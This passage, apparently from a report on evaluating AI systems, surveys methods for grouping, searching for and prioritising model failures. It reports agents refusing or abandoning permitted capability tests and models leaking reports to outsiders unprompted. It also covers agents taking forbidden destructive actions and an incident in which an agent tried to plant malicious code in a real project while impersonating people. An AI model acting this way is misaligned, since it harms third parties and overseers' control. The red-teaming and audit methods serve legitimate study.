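These were large improvements in 2022, but the method still missed almost two-thirds of the weaknesses that the researchers had planted. It can only find groups that its embedding model represents. If the embedding doesn't capture a small mark in the corner of an X-ray, the affected images will be scattered among the others. In tests on photographs with trained classifiers, outside embeddings gave nearly 15 points higher precision than the classifier's own internal representation, perhaps because a model that fails to detect a feature doesn't represent it well either. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and tell users to keep running ordinary evaluations on representative data.

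### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

Resemblance between failures is only indirect evidence that they share a cause. Wang and colleagues tried to identify causes more directly with InfEmbed, which groups test examples by the training examples that influenced the model's errors on them.

Their starting point is the influence function, an estimate of how the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) on a test example z would change if developers removed a training example z′ and retrained. The estimate is

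I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which measures how the loss on an example responds to small changes in each of the model's parameters. H is a matrix that describes how those gradients change, and it puts the two gradients on a common scale. Computing I for every training example gives each test example a list of influences, one per training example. Two test examples with similar lists are, in this sense, wrong for the same reason.

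The lists are as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses each one, typically to 100 numbers, and then runs K-means. K-means assigns every example to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. For each resulting group, the method can list the "opponents", the training examples that did most to cause the group's errors. A variant keeps splitting groups until it finds ones that meet a rule such as "at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy".

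InfEmbed had higher precision than *Domino* in eight of the nine combinations of data type and weakness type in the settings built for *Domino*. For rare slices in photographs, 65% of the ten most typical members of a group found by InfEmbed belonged to the true slice, compared with 40% for *Domino*. In a separate benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, more than any rival, but it had the highest rate of false discoveries, at 15%.

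One of its groups from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, combined misclassified vine snakes with misclassified analogue clocks. Influence connected failures that sorting by subject would have kept apart. The opponents were training images that contained clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes.

The results on news articles seem to be the best evidence that failures concentrate. A language model sorted 7,600 articles into four topics and made 475 errors. Nine of InfEmbed's 25 groups together contained 452 articles, of which the model classified only 3% correctly, so these groups held about 92% of the errors. In one group of 45 articles, the model labelled every business story as world news, perhaps because the stories mentioned countries.

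But part of this concentration comes from the method. Wang and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of it, two examples tend to share a group when their inputs are similar and the model makes the same kind of mistake on both, such as mistaking "business" for "world". With four topics, there are only 12 such mistakes. A developer could sort the errors into those 12 types in a spreadsheet and get 12 groups with 0% accuracy without learning what caused the errors. Another of the nine groups contained 139 articles, most of them labeled science and technology in the answer key but business by the model. Many were about technology companies, and the researchers suspect that the answer key was wrong. If so, retraining the model on that group could teach it the key's mistakes.

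InfEmbed needs the training data and the model's parameters, so outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can't use it. It also can't find errors that are missing from the test set. The opponents are just examples, so a person still has to examine them to work out which feature misled the model.

### Grouping test items by what they require

Large language models write free text, so there is usually no short list of labels to compare. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the items of a benchmark by the skill each one requires. It takes the items, a reference answer for each, and one model's score on every item, and arranges the items in a tree in four stages.

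1. A language model reads each item and its answer and describes the skill involved, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. K-means splits all the items into between two and ten clusters, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. It then splits each cluster in the same way, and continues downwards.
4. Starting from the bottom, a language model summarises the descriptions under each branching point, or node, into a name for that node.

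The root of the tree covers the whole benchmark, and each level below it covers narrower skills. To find weaknesses, *EvalTree* tests whether the model's accuracy at each node is significantly below a threshold that the user sets, using the same kind of binomial test as for the false-claim prompts. It reports a node as a weakness only if the node's larger children (20 items or more) also fall below the threshold. If a model is bad at abstract algebra and good at arithmetic, the test may flag "algebra" as a whole, but the method continues down the tree until it reaches the weak part.

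The differences can be large. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% of those that involved analysing shapes with trigonometry. When the researchers placed new items on a finished tree, models generally did badly on those in weak nodes, which suggests that the weaknesses weren't just due to chance in the original sample.

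Zeng and colleagues also tested whether knowing the weak groups leads to better repairs. They identified the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 4,000 MATH problems, then had a language model write two equally large sets of new training problems with solutions. For one set, the language model was given only a description of the benchmark's general skill. For the other, each problem targeted a weakness chosen at random from *EvalTree*'s list. On 1,000 held-out problems, targeted training improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as general training, and slightly more than training on problems drawn directly from the original 4,000. Targeted data also gave the largest gain for a second model on a programming benchmark.

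This is the best evidence for repairing by group, since it compares a developer who uses groups with one who doesn't and holds the amount of data fixed. However, the researchers call these experiments a proof of concept. They measured accuracy on the whole test set, so the main result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weak skills themselves. They also taught models to solve problems, which may work differently from teaching a model not to do something.

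*EvalTree* can still be useful for safety, as an analysis of Chatbot Arena showed. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a group of items about ethical and sensitive communication, some much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. The group included many requests for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Grouping these items revealed a problem with the voting, and changing GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it less safe.

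The tree depends only on the test items and their reference answers, so it is the same for every model and contains no information about how any model fails. Each item is on only one branch. In the invented evaluation, a language model asked to name the skill in each false-claim prompt might well answer "recalling historical dates" or "writing loops", and the 20 prompts would be spread across different branches. The developer could change the instructions to ask about the user's behaviour, but only after suspecting that it mattered.

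*EvalTree* tests every node at a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of nodes, so a large tree will produce some false alarms. It ignores nodes with fewer than five items, and the invented agent task shows why some minimum is necessary. If the expected failure rate is 4%, one failure in one attempt has a probability of 4%, which is below the 5% level and would count as significant if single items were allowed.

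### Grouping outputs by what went wrong

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) object in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that the subject of a question doesn't show why a model got it wrong. A wrong answer to a physics problem could come from bad physics, bad arithmetic, or a misreading of the question. Their method, ErrorMap, therefore works from the failed outputs, along with the original questions, any reference answers, and up to three correct answers from other models.

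A language model acts as the analyst and handles each failure separately. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the failed answer against each requirement, and quotes evidence. It then picks the first major error, on the reasoning that later mistakes often follow from it. It gives that error a short label, such as "missing historical basis", or leaves the label blank if it finds no error. In the invented evaluation, blank labels could help separate the judge's five mistakes from real failures.

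The next stage turns thousands of labels into a taxonomy. A language model proposes categories from a first batch of labels, revises them as it reads further batches, and reviews the final list for overlaps. Another pass assigns every label to a category. The method can then repeat the process within each category to produce subcategories.

Running ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures by 83 models across 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, which has 17 main categories. The most common, with 15.6% of the errors, is "missing required element", where the answer leaves out something the question required. "Specification misinterpretation" follows with 11.5%, and "logical reasoning error" with 9.1%. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were mostly slips such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving something out. A developer who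 responded to low scores on those benchmarks with more training in logic would address only part of the problem.

The taxonomy covered 95.2% of the sampled failures. To check the assignments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked a second language model to choose between an error's assigned label and a random one. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because a random label is often obviously wrong. More persuasive evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, where ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors was similar to one that the benchmark's creators had made by hand.

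ErrorMap would group the invented medical omissions, which the formal definition of a slice could not do. But because it analyzes only failures, it gives each category's share of the errors, not how often a situation leads to failure. It would show that ten of the 40 failures were agreements with false claims. To find the failure rate on false-claim prompts, someone would still have to count the ten that passed.

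Its categories are also broad by design. The language model is instructed to name general skills and avoid subject matter, for example to write "factual error" and not "incorrect anatomical knowledge". This makes it easier to compare models across many tests, but developers may need the missing detail to make a repair. The category "inappropriate refusal", for example, is meant for excessive refusals, yet one of its subcategories is "failure to refuse disallowed". Refusing harmless requests and granting harmful ones need opposite repairs, so a developer who saw only the top level could easily make the wrong one.

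### Which group to repair first

In the invented evaluation, a developer who repairs by group would probably begin with the false claims. The assistant fails half of these prompts, the failures have a clear description, and it would be easy to write new prompts to test a repair.

The developer might address the medical omissions next, depending on what the transcripts show. If 20 of the 24 answers leave out a warning about combining medicines, one instruction might fix most of them. If each answer leaves out something unrelated to the others, the label "omission" describes the failures but doesn't identify anything the developer could change.

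Groups divide the failures into separate jobs, but the developer still needs exposure and severity to put those jobs in order.

The deleted backup is harder to group because it is a single case. Every method here would either leave it out or put it in a broader category. A developer could build a group around it by writing more tasks in which an agent has the chance to delete something it shouldn't, but someone would first have to notice the case and decide it was worth pursuing.

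## How evaluators find the extent of a failure

The grouping methods described so far sort cases that are already in the log, so they have very little to sort when a failure is common in real use but appears only once or twice in the test. Suppose one request in 500 belongs to a group on which an assistant always fails. A random test of 1,000 requests would contain two of them on average and would have a 14% chance of containing none. A developer can't tell from two failing cases whether the problem is with file servers, with deletions in general, or with any task in which the agent is short of disk space.

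To find the extent of a failure, evaluators determine which other situations trigger it and how often the system fails in them. They can write new tests based on known failures or search existing transcripts for more examples.

Language models have made the first approach much easier. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the bad replies. This produced tens of thousands of failing cases, including replies that leaked training data or sent users to real phone numbers. Evaluators still have to sort a collection of that size, and it may contain many versions of one failure and none of another. Newer methods use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

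### Searching near and far from known failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few failures on an existing benchmark and searches outwards for more. It uses five capability benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge and basic programming, because failures are easier to verify when the questions have known answers. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on safety failures, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. The method has six steps.

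1. The evaluator runs benchmark questions until some of them fail. Each failure becomes a starting point.
2. The program chooses between a broad and a local search, and then chooses an earlier question to build on.
3. A language model writes a new question. In a broad search, it sees typical examples of the topics covered so far and has to find a different one. In a local search, it keeps the topic and changes a detail, such as a name or a quantity. It can search the web and run code to check the answer.
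4. The tested model answers, a judge model compares the answer with the reference, and the program updates its failure counts. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out, which in the main experiments was 100 questions per benchmark.
5. A language model describes what went wrong in each failure. The program computes an embedding of the question and this description together, and a clustering program groups the embeddings.
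6. A language model writes a description of each group.

The choice in step 2 balances two aims, returning to places where the model often fails and trying places with few tests so far. Each candidate gets the score

p + β√(ln N / n)

Here p is the share of failures among the new questions built on the candidate, n is the number of those questions, N is the number built on the candidate's parent in the search tree, and β is the weight the program gives to exploration. Suppose N is 40 and β is 1. A candidate with 12 failures in 20 questions scores 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03. A candidate with one failure in four scores 0.25 + 0.96 = 1.21, so the program tries that one next despite its lower failure rate.

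A short calculation supports local search. If each variation on a failing question fails independently with probability at least p, then n variations will include at least one more failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and ten variations, this lower bound is 89%. But the calculation assumes that variations on a failing question tend to fail too, which is often what the developer wants to find out. Finding one more failure also doesn't show where the group of failures ends.

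The embeddings in step 5 include both the question and the error, because embeddings of questions alone would mostly sort failures by subject. The clustering program, HDBSCAN, finds regions where many points lie close together and keeps those that remain distinct as it varies how close the points have to be. Unlike K-means, which assigns every case to a cluster, it labels isolated cases as noise. In five models' results, it labeled between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise. Some of these may be one-off mistakes, and others may belong to groups in which the search found only one failure.

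Step 6 addresses the extent of the failure most directly. The language model receives a few failures from the centre of the group and a few from its edge, with each edge case paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. Without the passing cases, the description tends to be too broad. For example, if an agent deletes a folder called "old" without asking but asks before deleting an otherwise identical folder called "payroll", the pair suggests a narrower description than "deletes folders without asking".

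### What the number of groups shows

The 12 tested models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions across the five benchmarks. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in use, because the program keeps returning to places where it has found failures. They also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% on average and had six failure groups when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, but failed 56% and had 11 groups when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them.

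Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's average error rate and its number of failure groups. They take this to mean that models with higher error rates have more diverse failures, and that the group count is not an artefact of the method. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence. Each model faced 500 questions, so HDBSCAN had 400 failures to group from a model with an 80% error rate and 200 from one with a 40% error rate. Because HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, it will usually find more groups among more points, even if the two models fail in the same variety of ways. Clustering an equal number of failures from each model would be a fairer test.

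The correlation also does not mean that a developer could work out the number of groups from the error rate. In a separate comparison of older and newer models from OpenAI and Mistral, three models had 16 groups each, with error rates of 57%, 75% and 81%.

The search seems to reveal finer distinctions than a fixed benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's failures on the existing benchmarks formed four groups with an average of 60 members, while the failures from the search formed 19 groups with an average of 13. Both sets contained about 240 grouped failures, so the extra groups didn't come from having more failures to sort. However, a local search writes several versions of one question, and these lie close together when embedded. Some of the small, dense groups may therefore reflect where the program concentrated its search more than where the model is weak.

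### Dividing a small test budget

A developer who has already sorted tests into groups may want to know which groups a new model fails on without running every test. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tests mainly by which models fail them, so a chemistry question and a coding task go into the same group if the same models tend to fail both. Saban ran 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed, and used the results of 18 models to sort these into 25 groups.

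The method tests a new model on at least three tasks from each group and divides the remaining tasks among the groups in proportion to their size. The invented evaluation shows why a minimum helps. If the developer can do 50 more runs and follows the original mix of prompts, about 30 will go to medical advice, one to false claims, 19 to the assorted requests and almost certainly none to the agent task. With a minimum of three in each category, the split is roughly 26, four, 17 and three.

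Saban held out each model in turn, built the groups from the other 17, and checked how well a small sample recovered the held-out model's ranking of groups from weakest to strongest. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With 50 tasks, the method reached 0.81, meaning about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Random selection reached 0.34, or about 67% of pairs. With 100 tasks, simply balancing the sample across the six benchmarks reached 0.76, slightly better than the method's 0.74.

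The figure of 25 groups for 50 tasks seems inconsistent with the stated minimum of three tasks per group, which would require 75 tasks. An appendix reports nine groups before any subdivision, which 27 tasks would cover. Three tasks per group can also reveal only a severe weakness, because a model that fails 10% of the tasks in a group will pass all three about 73% of the time.

A more serious doubt concerns the groups themselves. All four leading models failed 453 of the 500 problems in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, but only four of the 164 in HumanEval, another set of programming exercises. It seems more likely that MBPP was scored incorrectly than that the models can do one set and not the other. Those 453 problems make up more than a third of the tasks Saban grouped.

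Saban's study of longer conversations better shows how grouping by results can show the extent of a failure. The study tested five models on 363 conversations of different lengths, designed to measure skills such as keeping to a format or remembering earlier instructions. The largest group contained 162 conversations, mostly the longest ones, and all five models failed them regardless of the skill involved. A developer who tested only single questions wouldn't have seen this group, and one who sorted failures by skill might have started several repairs for what could be one problem with long conversations.

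### Searching for categories of query

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for whole categories of query that lead a model to break its character specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Each category is a description in ordinary language, such as "a user asks for frank criticism of a poem written for a relative's funeral" (an invented example), where the model might break the specification by praising the poem insincerely.

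Rahn and colleagues aim to find failures that are rare in any one test but likely to happen once a model has many users. Fixed tests tend to miss these failures. Methods that optimise the wording of a prompt find failures, but often with strings of text that no ordinary user would type. Rahn and colleagues instead look for categories of prompts that are general enough to come up in real use and specific enough to trigger the failure reliably.

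A category is useful because a developer can measure both its failure rate and its exposure. Suppose one query in 10,000 fits the funeral description and the assistant breaks its specification on half of those queries, which makes 50 violations per million queries. A random test of 1,000 queries would have about a 90% chance of containing no query that fits, but a developer with the description can write 100 examples in a morning and use them to estimate the failure rate. The developer could then estimate the exposure by counting how many queries in a sample of real ones fit the description.

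Widening the description to "a user asks for feedback on personal writing" would cover more queries, but probably with a lower failure rate. If the rate stays near 50%, the original category was too narrow to describe the failure. If it falls to 2%, the funeral context may contribute to the failure. A search that rewards reliable violations may not make this comparison, so the developer has to test the wider category as well.

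### Exploratory audits

Some failures appear only after a long exchange or when an agent has tools it can misuse. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for exploring these situations. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether an AI financial adviser resists a change to its goals. An auditor model then invents the setting, plays the user and simulates the tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation, and researchers use the scores to choose which transcripts to read.

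In the pilot study, five models each used 111 instructions to audit 14 models, producing 555 transcripts for each tested model. The average scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, since many of the instructions weren't written to elicit the behaviour that a given score measures. They are more useful for comparing models.

One case study shows how an audit can map the extent of a behaviour. Some models working as agents in fictional companies found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders without permission. The researchers read the transcripts, identified four factors that might matter, and varied them in controlled experiments. They also tested wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets, and the models sometimes tried to report that too. The behaviour extended beyond cases of real harm, so the models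 seemed to be responding partly to how the story was set up. A developer who had seen only reports of serious fraud might have described the group of failures much too narrowly.

Petri still depends on someone knowing roughly what to look for. Anthropic reports that current models aren't very good at inventing audit strategies, but are good at turning one instruction into many similar ones. That suits a developer who has a single failing case, and Anthropic's repair agent A3 also starts by expanding one failing case into more. Early auditors asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios, or gave up after one refusal, and later versions still do some of this. A second version of Petri, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and better ways to keep the tested model from noticing the test.

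### Reading the transcripts already on file

Before writing new tests, evaluators can check how often a behaviour occurs in the runs they already have. The UK AI Security Institute has published a full account of one example, the study of 6,390 hacking attempts mentioned in the first section. Nine agents each made ten attempts at each of 71 exercises, which required them to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, so nobody could read them all.

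The researchers began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten exercises and noticed that some agents refused the task and others stopped trying. They then looked for signs of these behaviours across the whole collection. About 30% of the transcripts from one agent, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were variants of a refusal. B4 usually entered its refusals in the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

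A search for one exact apology found it in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another agent, B5. A usage-policy warning from the model's provider appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. AISI's shorter summary attributes the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings to two different agents, but the full account attributes both to B5.

The exercises measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack, so a failure is less reassuring when it comes from a refusal, which shows only that the model didn't try. If an agent refuses 30% of its tasks and solves another 30%, its pass rate is 30%, but it solved 43% of the tasks it attempted. It might also have solved some of the tasks it refused if someone had persuaded it to try. The researchers concluded that they couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. Similarly, when a provider's filter interrupts an attempt,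 the result reflects both the model and the filter.

The right response also depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of whether a model refuses to help with hacking, B4's apologies would count as passes. In a test of what the model can do, they are a fault in the evaluation, and the evaluator should fix the set-up before anyone retrains the model. Different instructions might have helped the agents that gave up to solve more tasks, but the study didn't test this.

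Keyword searches find only the phrases that someone thinks to look for, so the researchers also had GPT-4.1 check each message for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided", in any wording. Checking single messages worked better than checking whole transcripts. On unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages from agents B1, B2 and B3 said that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The researchers spot-checked these labels but did not measure their accuracy statistically.

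### Cost, coverage and human reading

| Method | Main cost | What it can reach | What people still need to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | Under $0.10 per new question | New questions with checkable answers | Samples of questions, answers and group descriptions |
| FailureScope | About 50 runs per new model, after running a large pool of tasks on many models | Tasks already in the pool | Examples from each group, to check its label |
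| Category search | Enough queries per category to estimate a failure rate | Ordinary queries that fit a short description | Example queries and replies |
| Petri | Long simulated conversations | Scenarios that someone has suggested, including ones with tools | The transcripts that the judge picks out |
| Transcript reading | Very little for keyword searches, about £30 per statement to scan 90 long transcripts | Runs already on file | A first sample, then checks on the labels |

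At these prices, 500 questions for ProbeLLM would cost less than $50. Scanning all 6,390 hacking transcripts for a single statement would cost up to about £2,100, and probably less, because the 90 scanned transcripts were among the longest. People's time is likely to be the larger expense. Five annotators confirmed about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers, and each wrong reference answer that goes unnoticed can add a false failure to a group.

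For the deleted backup in the invented evaluation, the easiest first step is to search old transcripts for other deletions. The search should include tasks that passed, because the judge may have checked only whether the agent finished the job. The developer could then write 20 variations on the task, changing the type of file, the instructions and the free disk space. Suppose the agent deletes something without permission in six of them, and all six are among the eight in which the disk is nearly full. That would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so a nearly full disk is a likely trigger. The developer also has a rough failure rate, and the 12 passing cases with more free space help show where the failure stops.

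If the agent passes all 20, its failure rate on tasks like these could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer might accept that rate for a missing detail in a medical answer, but probably not for the loss of a company's only backup.

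## The view that the most serious failures come first

Safety engineers define risk by combining how likely a harmful event is with how much harm it does. On this view, a developer should first fix the failures with the worst consequences, even if they barely affect the pass rate.

In its simplest form, the argument is a calculation of expected harm, p × e × s, where p is the chance that the system fails when a certain situation arises, e is how often that situation arises in use, and s is the harm that one failure does. Suppose an assistant handles ten million conversations a month. One failure affects one conversation in 100 and wastes a minute of the user's time, which adds up to about 1,700 hours a month. Another affects one conversation in a million, or ten a month, but each time it destroys a year of somebody's work, about 2,000 hours. That adds up to 20,000 hours a month, about 12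 times the total for the common failure.

Other reasons to put grave failures first don't depend on multiplying a failure's rate by its severity. Engineers get many chances to notice a frequent failure, but a catastrophic one may do all its damage the first time, and a developer who waits for enough cases to estimate its rate has to accept the harm in the meantime. The rate also may not affect the decision, and a single recorded case can be enough to justify a repair. If blocking unconfirmed deletions takes an afternoon, the developer should probably do it whether the agent deletes backups in 3% of such tasks or in all of them.

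Software companies have long sorted bug reports by severity, in a process they call triage. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on the subject. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, handles around 300 bug reports a day, far more than its engineers can investigate in depth. Besides rating severity, teams merge duplicate reports, classify the type of problem and find the right people to fix it. The word comes from French military medicine, where the aim was to save as many lives as possible with limited resources. Doctors therefore had to consider what treatment could achieve as well as how bad the injuries were, and a patient who would recover could be treated before one with worse injuries who wouldn't.

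### How safety benchmarks handle exposure and severity

Most safety benchmarks give a developer little help with this kind of sorting. A 2026 review of 210 of them found that 79% relied on pass or fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those, or one in 15 of all the benchmarks, justified the levels they used. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model was tested on single exchanges, which can't reveal the harm an agent might do over many steps.

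The review proposes to correct benchmark results for exposure first. Its formula is

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rate is the share of a category's harmful requests that the model declines. The review's refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and its prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, recomputed per 100,000 queries.

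| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 65.3% | 5.93% | 2,058 |
| Violence and extremism | 68.2% | 0.79% | 251 |
| Hate and toxicity | 86.0% | 0.14% | 20 |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 0.05% | 8 |

In the review's current version, the printed results for sexual content and violence match the formula for all 20 models. GPT-4 Turbo refuses requests in those two categories at nearly the same rate, but the formula predicts about eight times as many failures for sexual content because users request it more often.

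The correction can also change which model looks safer. Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests on average across the four categories, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refuses 82.9%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, Claude has about 2,000 expected failures per 100,000 queries. Llama has fewer, 1,370, because it refuses more of the sexual requests.

The formula assumes that a model fails on real queries as often as on benchmark prompts in the same category. This seems doubtful, since benchmark prompts are written to test refusal and many real queries in a category are probably milder. According to the review, WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and the figures are meant to illustrate how much prevalence matters.

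Exposure alone also treats an explicit story and practical help with an attack as equally bad. The review therefore adds a third factor, severity, and works through an example about copyright. It estimates the yearly legal cost to a chatbot company whose model reproduces protected text when users try to trick it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's restrictions. The inputs are:

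- a failure rate of 0.6% on such prompts;
- jailbreaks in about 1% of queries;
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment;
- 3.65 million queries a year; and
- a typical court award of $31,591.

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which the review rounds to $10,000. The review had no estimate of how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so it used the figure for all jailbreaks. But the severity term affects the result more than these approximations do. Most of the awards in the review's data, which come from 202 American cases, fall between $345 and $2.9 million. The expected cost is about $150 a year with the lower figure and about $1.3 million with the higher one.

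The review's other example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for advice about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, so their pass rates were the same. But the review estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm is about 14 times as great, mainly because it assumes that 59% of these teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. The weighted figure is more useful to a public health agency deciding which company to approach first, although it estimates potential harm, not how many teenagers were actually hurt.

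### What each severity level triggers

Harm is often impossible to express in dollars or hours, so many organisations sort failures into a few levels of severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts a four-level scale from MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard widely used in defence and aerospace. A failure's level determines what happens next.

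| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the integrity of the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on the output |
| L3, marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | Check a sample from time to time |
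| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect on operations | Handle automatically or defer |

Unlike a single ranked list, the scale determines what kind of attention a failure gets. One L1 failure stops the system even if the next thousand cases are fine, whereas an L3 failure can happen every day without anyone reviewing individual cases.

Boston and colleagues tested the scheme on an early-stage system for an accounting audit. They ran the system 220 times on invented sets of documents, some with planted errors. Fixed rules put 10,210 findings at L3 and 243 at L2. Sending only the L2 findings to people cut the number of cases for human review by a factor of 43.

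That is a large saving, but its value depends on whether the rules found the failures that mattered. The monitoring could not tell runs with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the parts of the system fitted together masked the difference. A severity scale can only rank detected failures, so a serious accounting error could have passed through this system without receiving a level.

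The L2 findings also seem to have resulted largely from those same defects. One gap between the system's parts appeared in every run. A developer who worked through the 243 critical findings one at a time could spend weeks on the effects of that gap, so it would be sensible to look for a shared fault among the severe cases before repairing any of them separately.

### Frequent failures and destructive actions

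The agent benchmark *DynamicMCPBench*, described in the first section, shows that serious failures can be much rarer than milder ones. Incomplete aggregation made up 49% of its classified failures, while agents used a forbidden destructive tool in only 75 of the 8,496 runs that made one available.

A developer who wanted a higher score would have a strong reason to work on aggregation failures, in which a model stops before gathering all the required information. Across the 24 tested models, the rate of this failure had a correlation of −0.98 with the overall score, so the models that failed this way most often also scored lowest. For the user, the result is usually an incomplete answer. Some of these failures may not be real. When people checked one model's results, they would have passed 230 of the 461 that the automatic scorer failed.

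On the benchmark, any run that includes a forbidden action fails outright, but it gets the same zero as a run that left out a share price. Someone reading the scores can't tell whether a model lost points by being incomplete or by destroying data.

If agents took a forbidden, destructive action in 0.9% of tasks like these, a company that ran 100 such tasks a day would have about six a week. The benchmark ran in a sealed-off test environment, so the actions did no damage. How much damage they would have done elsewhere depends on what each tool could destroy, which the count of 75 doesn't show.

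### An incident in 122 test runs

In July 2026, AISI faced a grave failure outside a sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agents stayed within the limits of the test in 112 of 122 runs. In the other ten, they took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

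Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of runs overall, but the rate differed greatly between models. They occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not independent events.

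In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it reports that several came close and that preventing harm in those cases depended on human vigilance.

The institute learned from this case, as it could not have from the rate, that an agent would try to deceive strangers to complete a test, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It also learned that its monitoring for unusual network traffic worked, since that raised the alarm, but that it had no monitoring of the agents' actions as they happened. It is now adding that, along with tighter controls on internet access.

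The institute stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. This was the L1 response on the four-level scale, and collecting more runs first to learn whether the true rate was 8% or 2% would have made no sense.

The incident also gave researchers a reason to measure how often the model would repeat its attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript of the most serious case. The model began the attack again in 83% of these replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. The replays suggest that the attack was the likely outcome once the agent had reached that point, but they don't show how often an agent would get there.

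In a separate experiment, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its progress so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then did so anyway. The experiment suggests that a clearer warning would not be enough to fix this failure.

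AISI also built a simulation in which models could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. Still, within about two months, a single serious incident had led to a test that other developers could use to check their own models for the same failure.

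### Reweighting the invented evaluation

The invented evaluation had 600 medical prompts and 20 prompts with false claims, so medical omissions produced 2.4 failures per 100 prompts and agreements with false claims produced 1. Suppose the developer now learns that medical questions do make up 60% of use, but that users state a false claim in 20% of conversations. Suppose also that the agent has an opportunity to delete a backup in one conversation in 10,000.

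| Group | Share of real use | Failure rate in the test | Expected failures per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 60% | 4% | 2.4 |
| User states a false claim | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Agent could delete a backup | 0.01% | 3% to 100% | 0.0003 to 0.01 |

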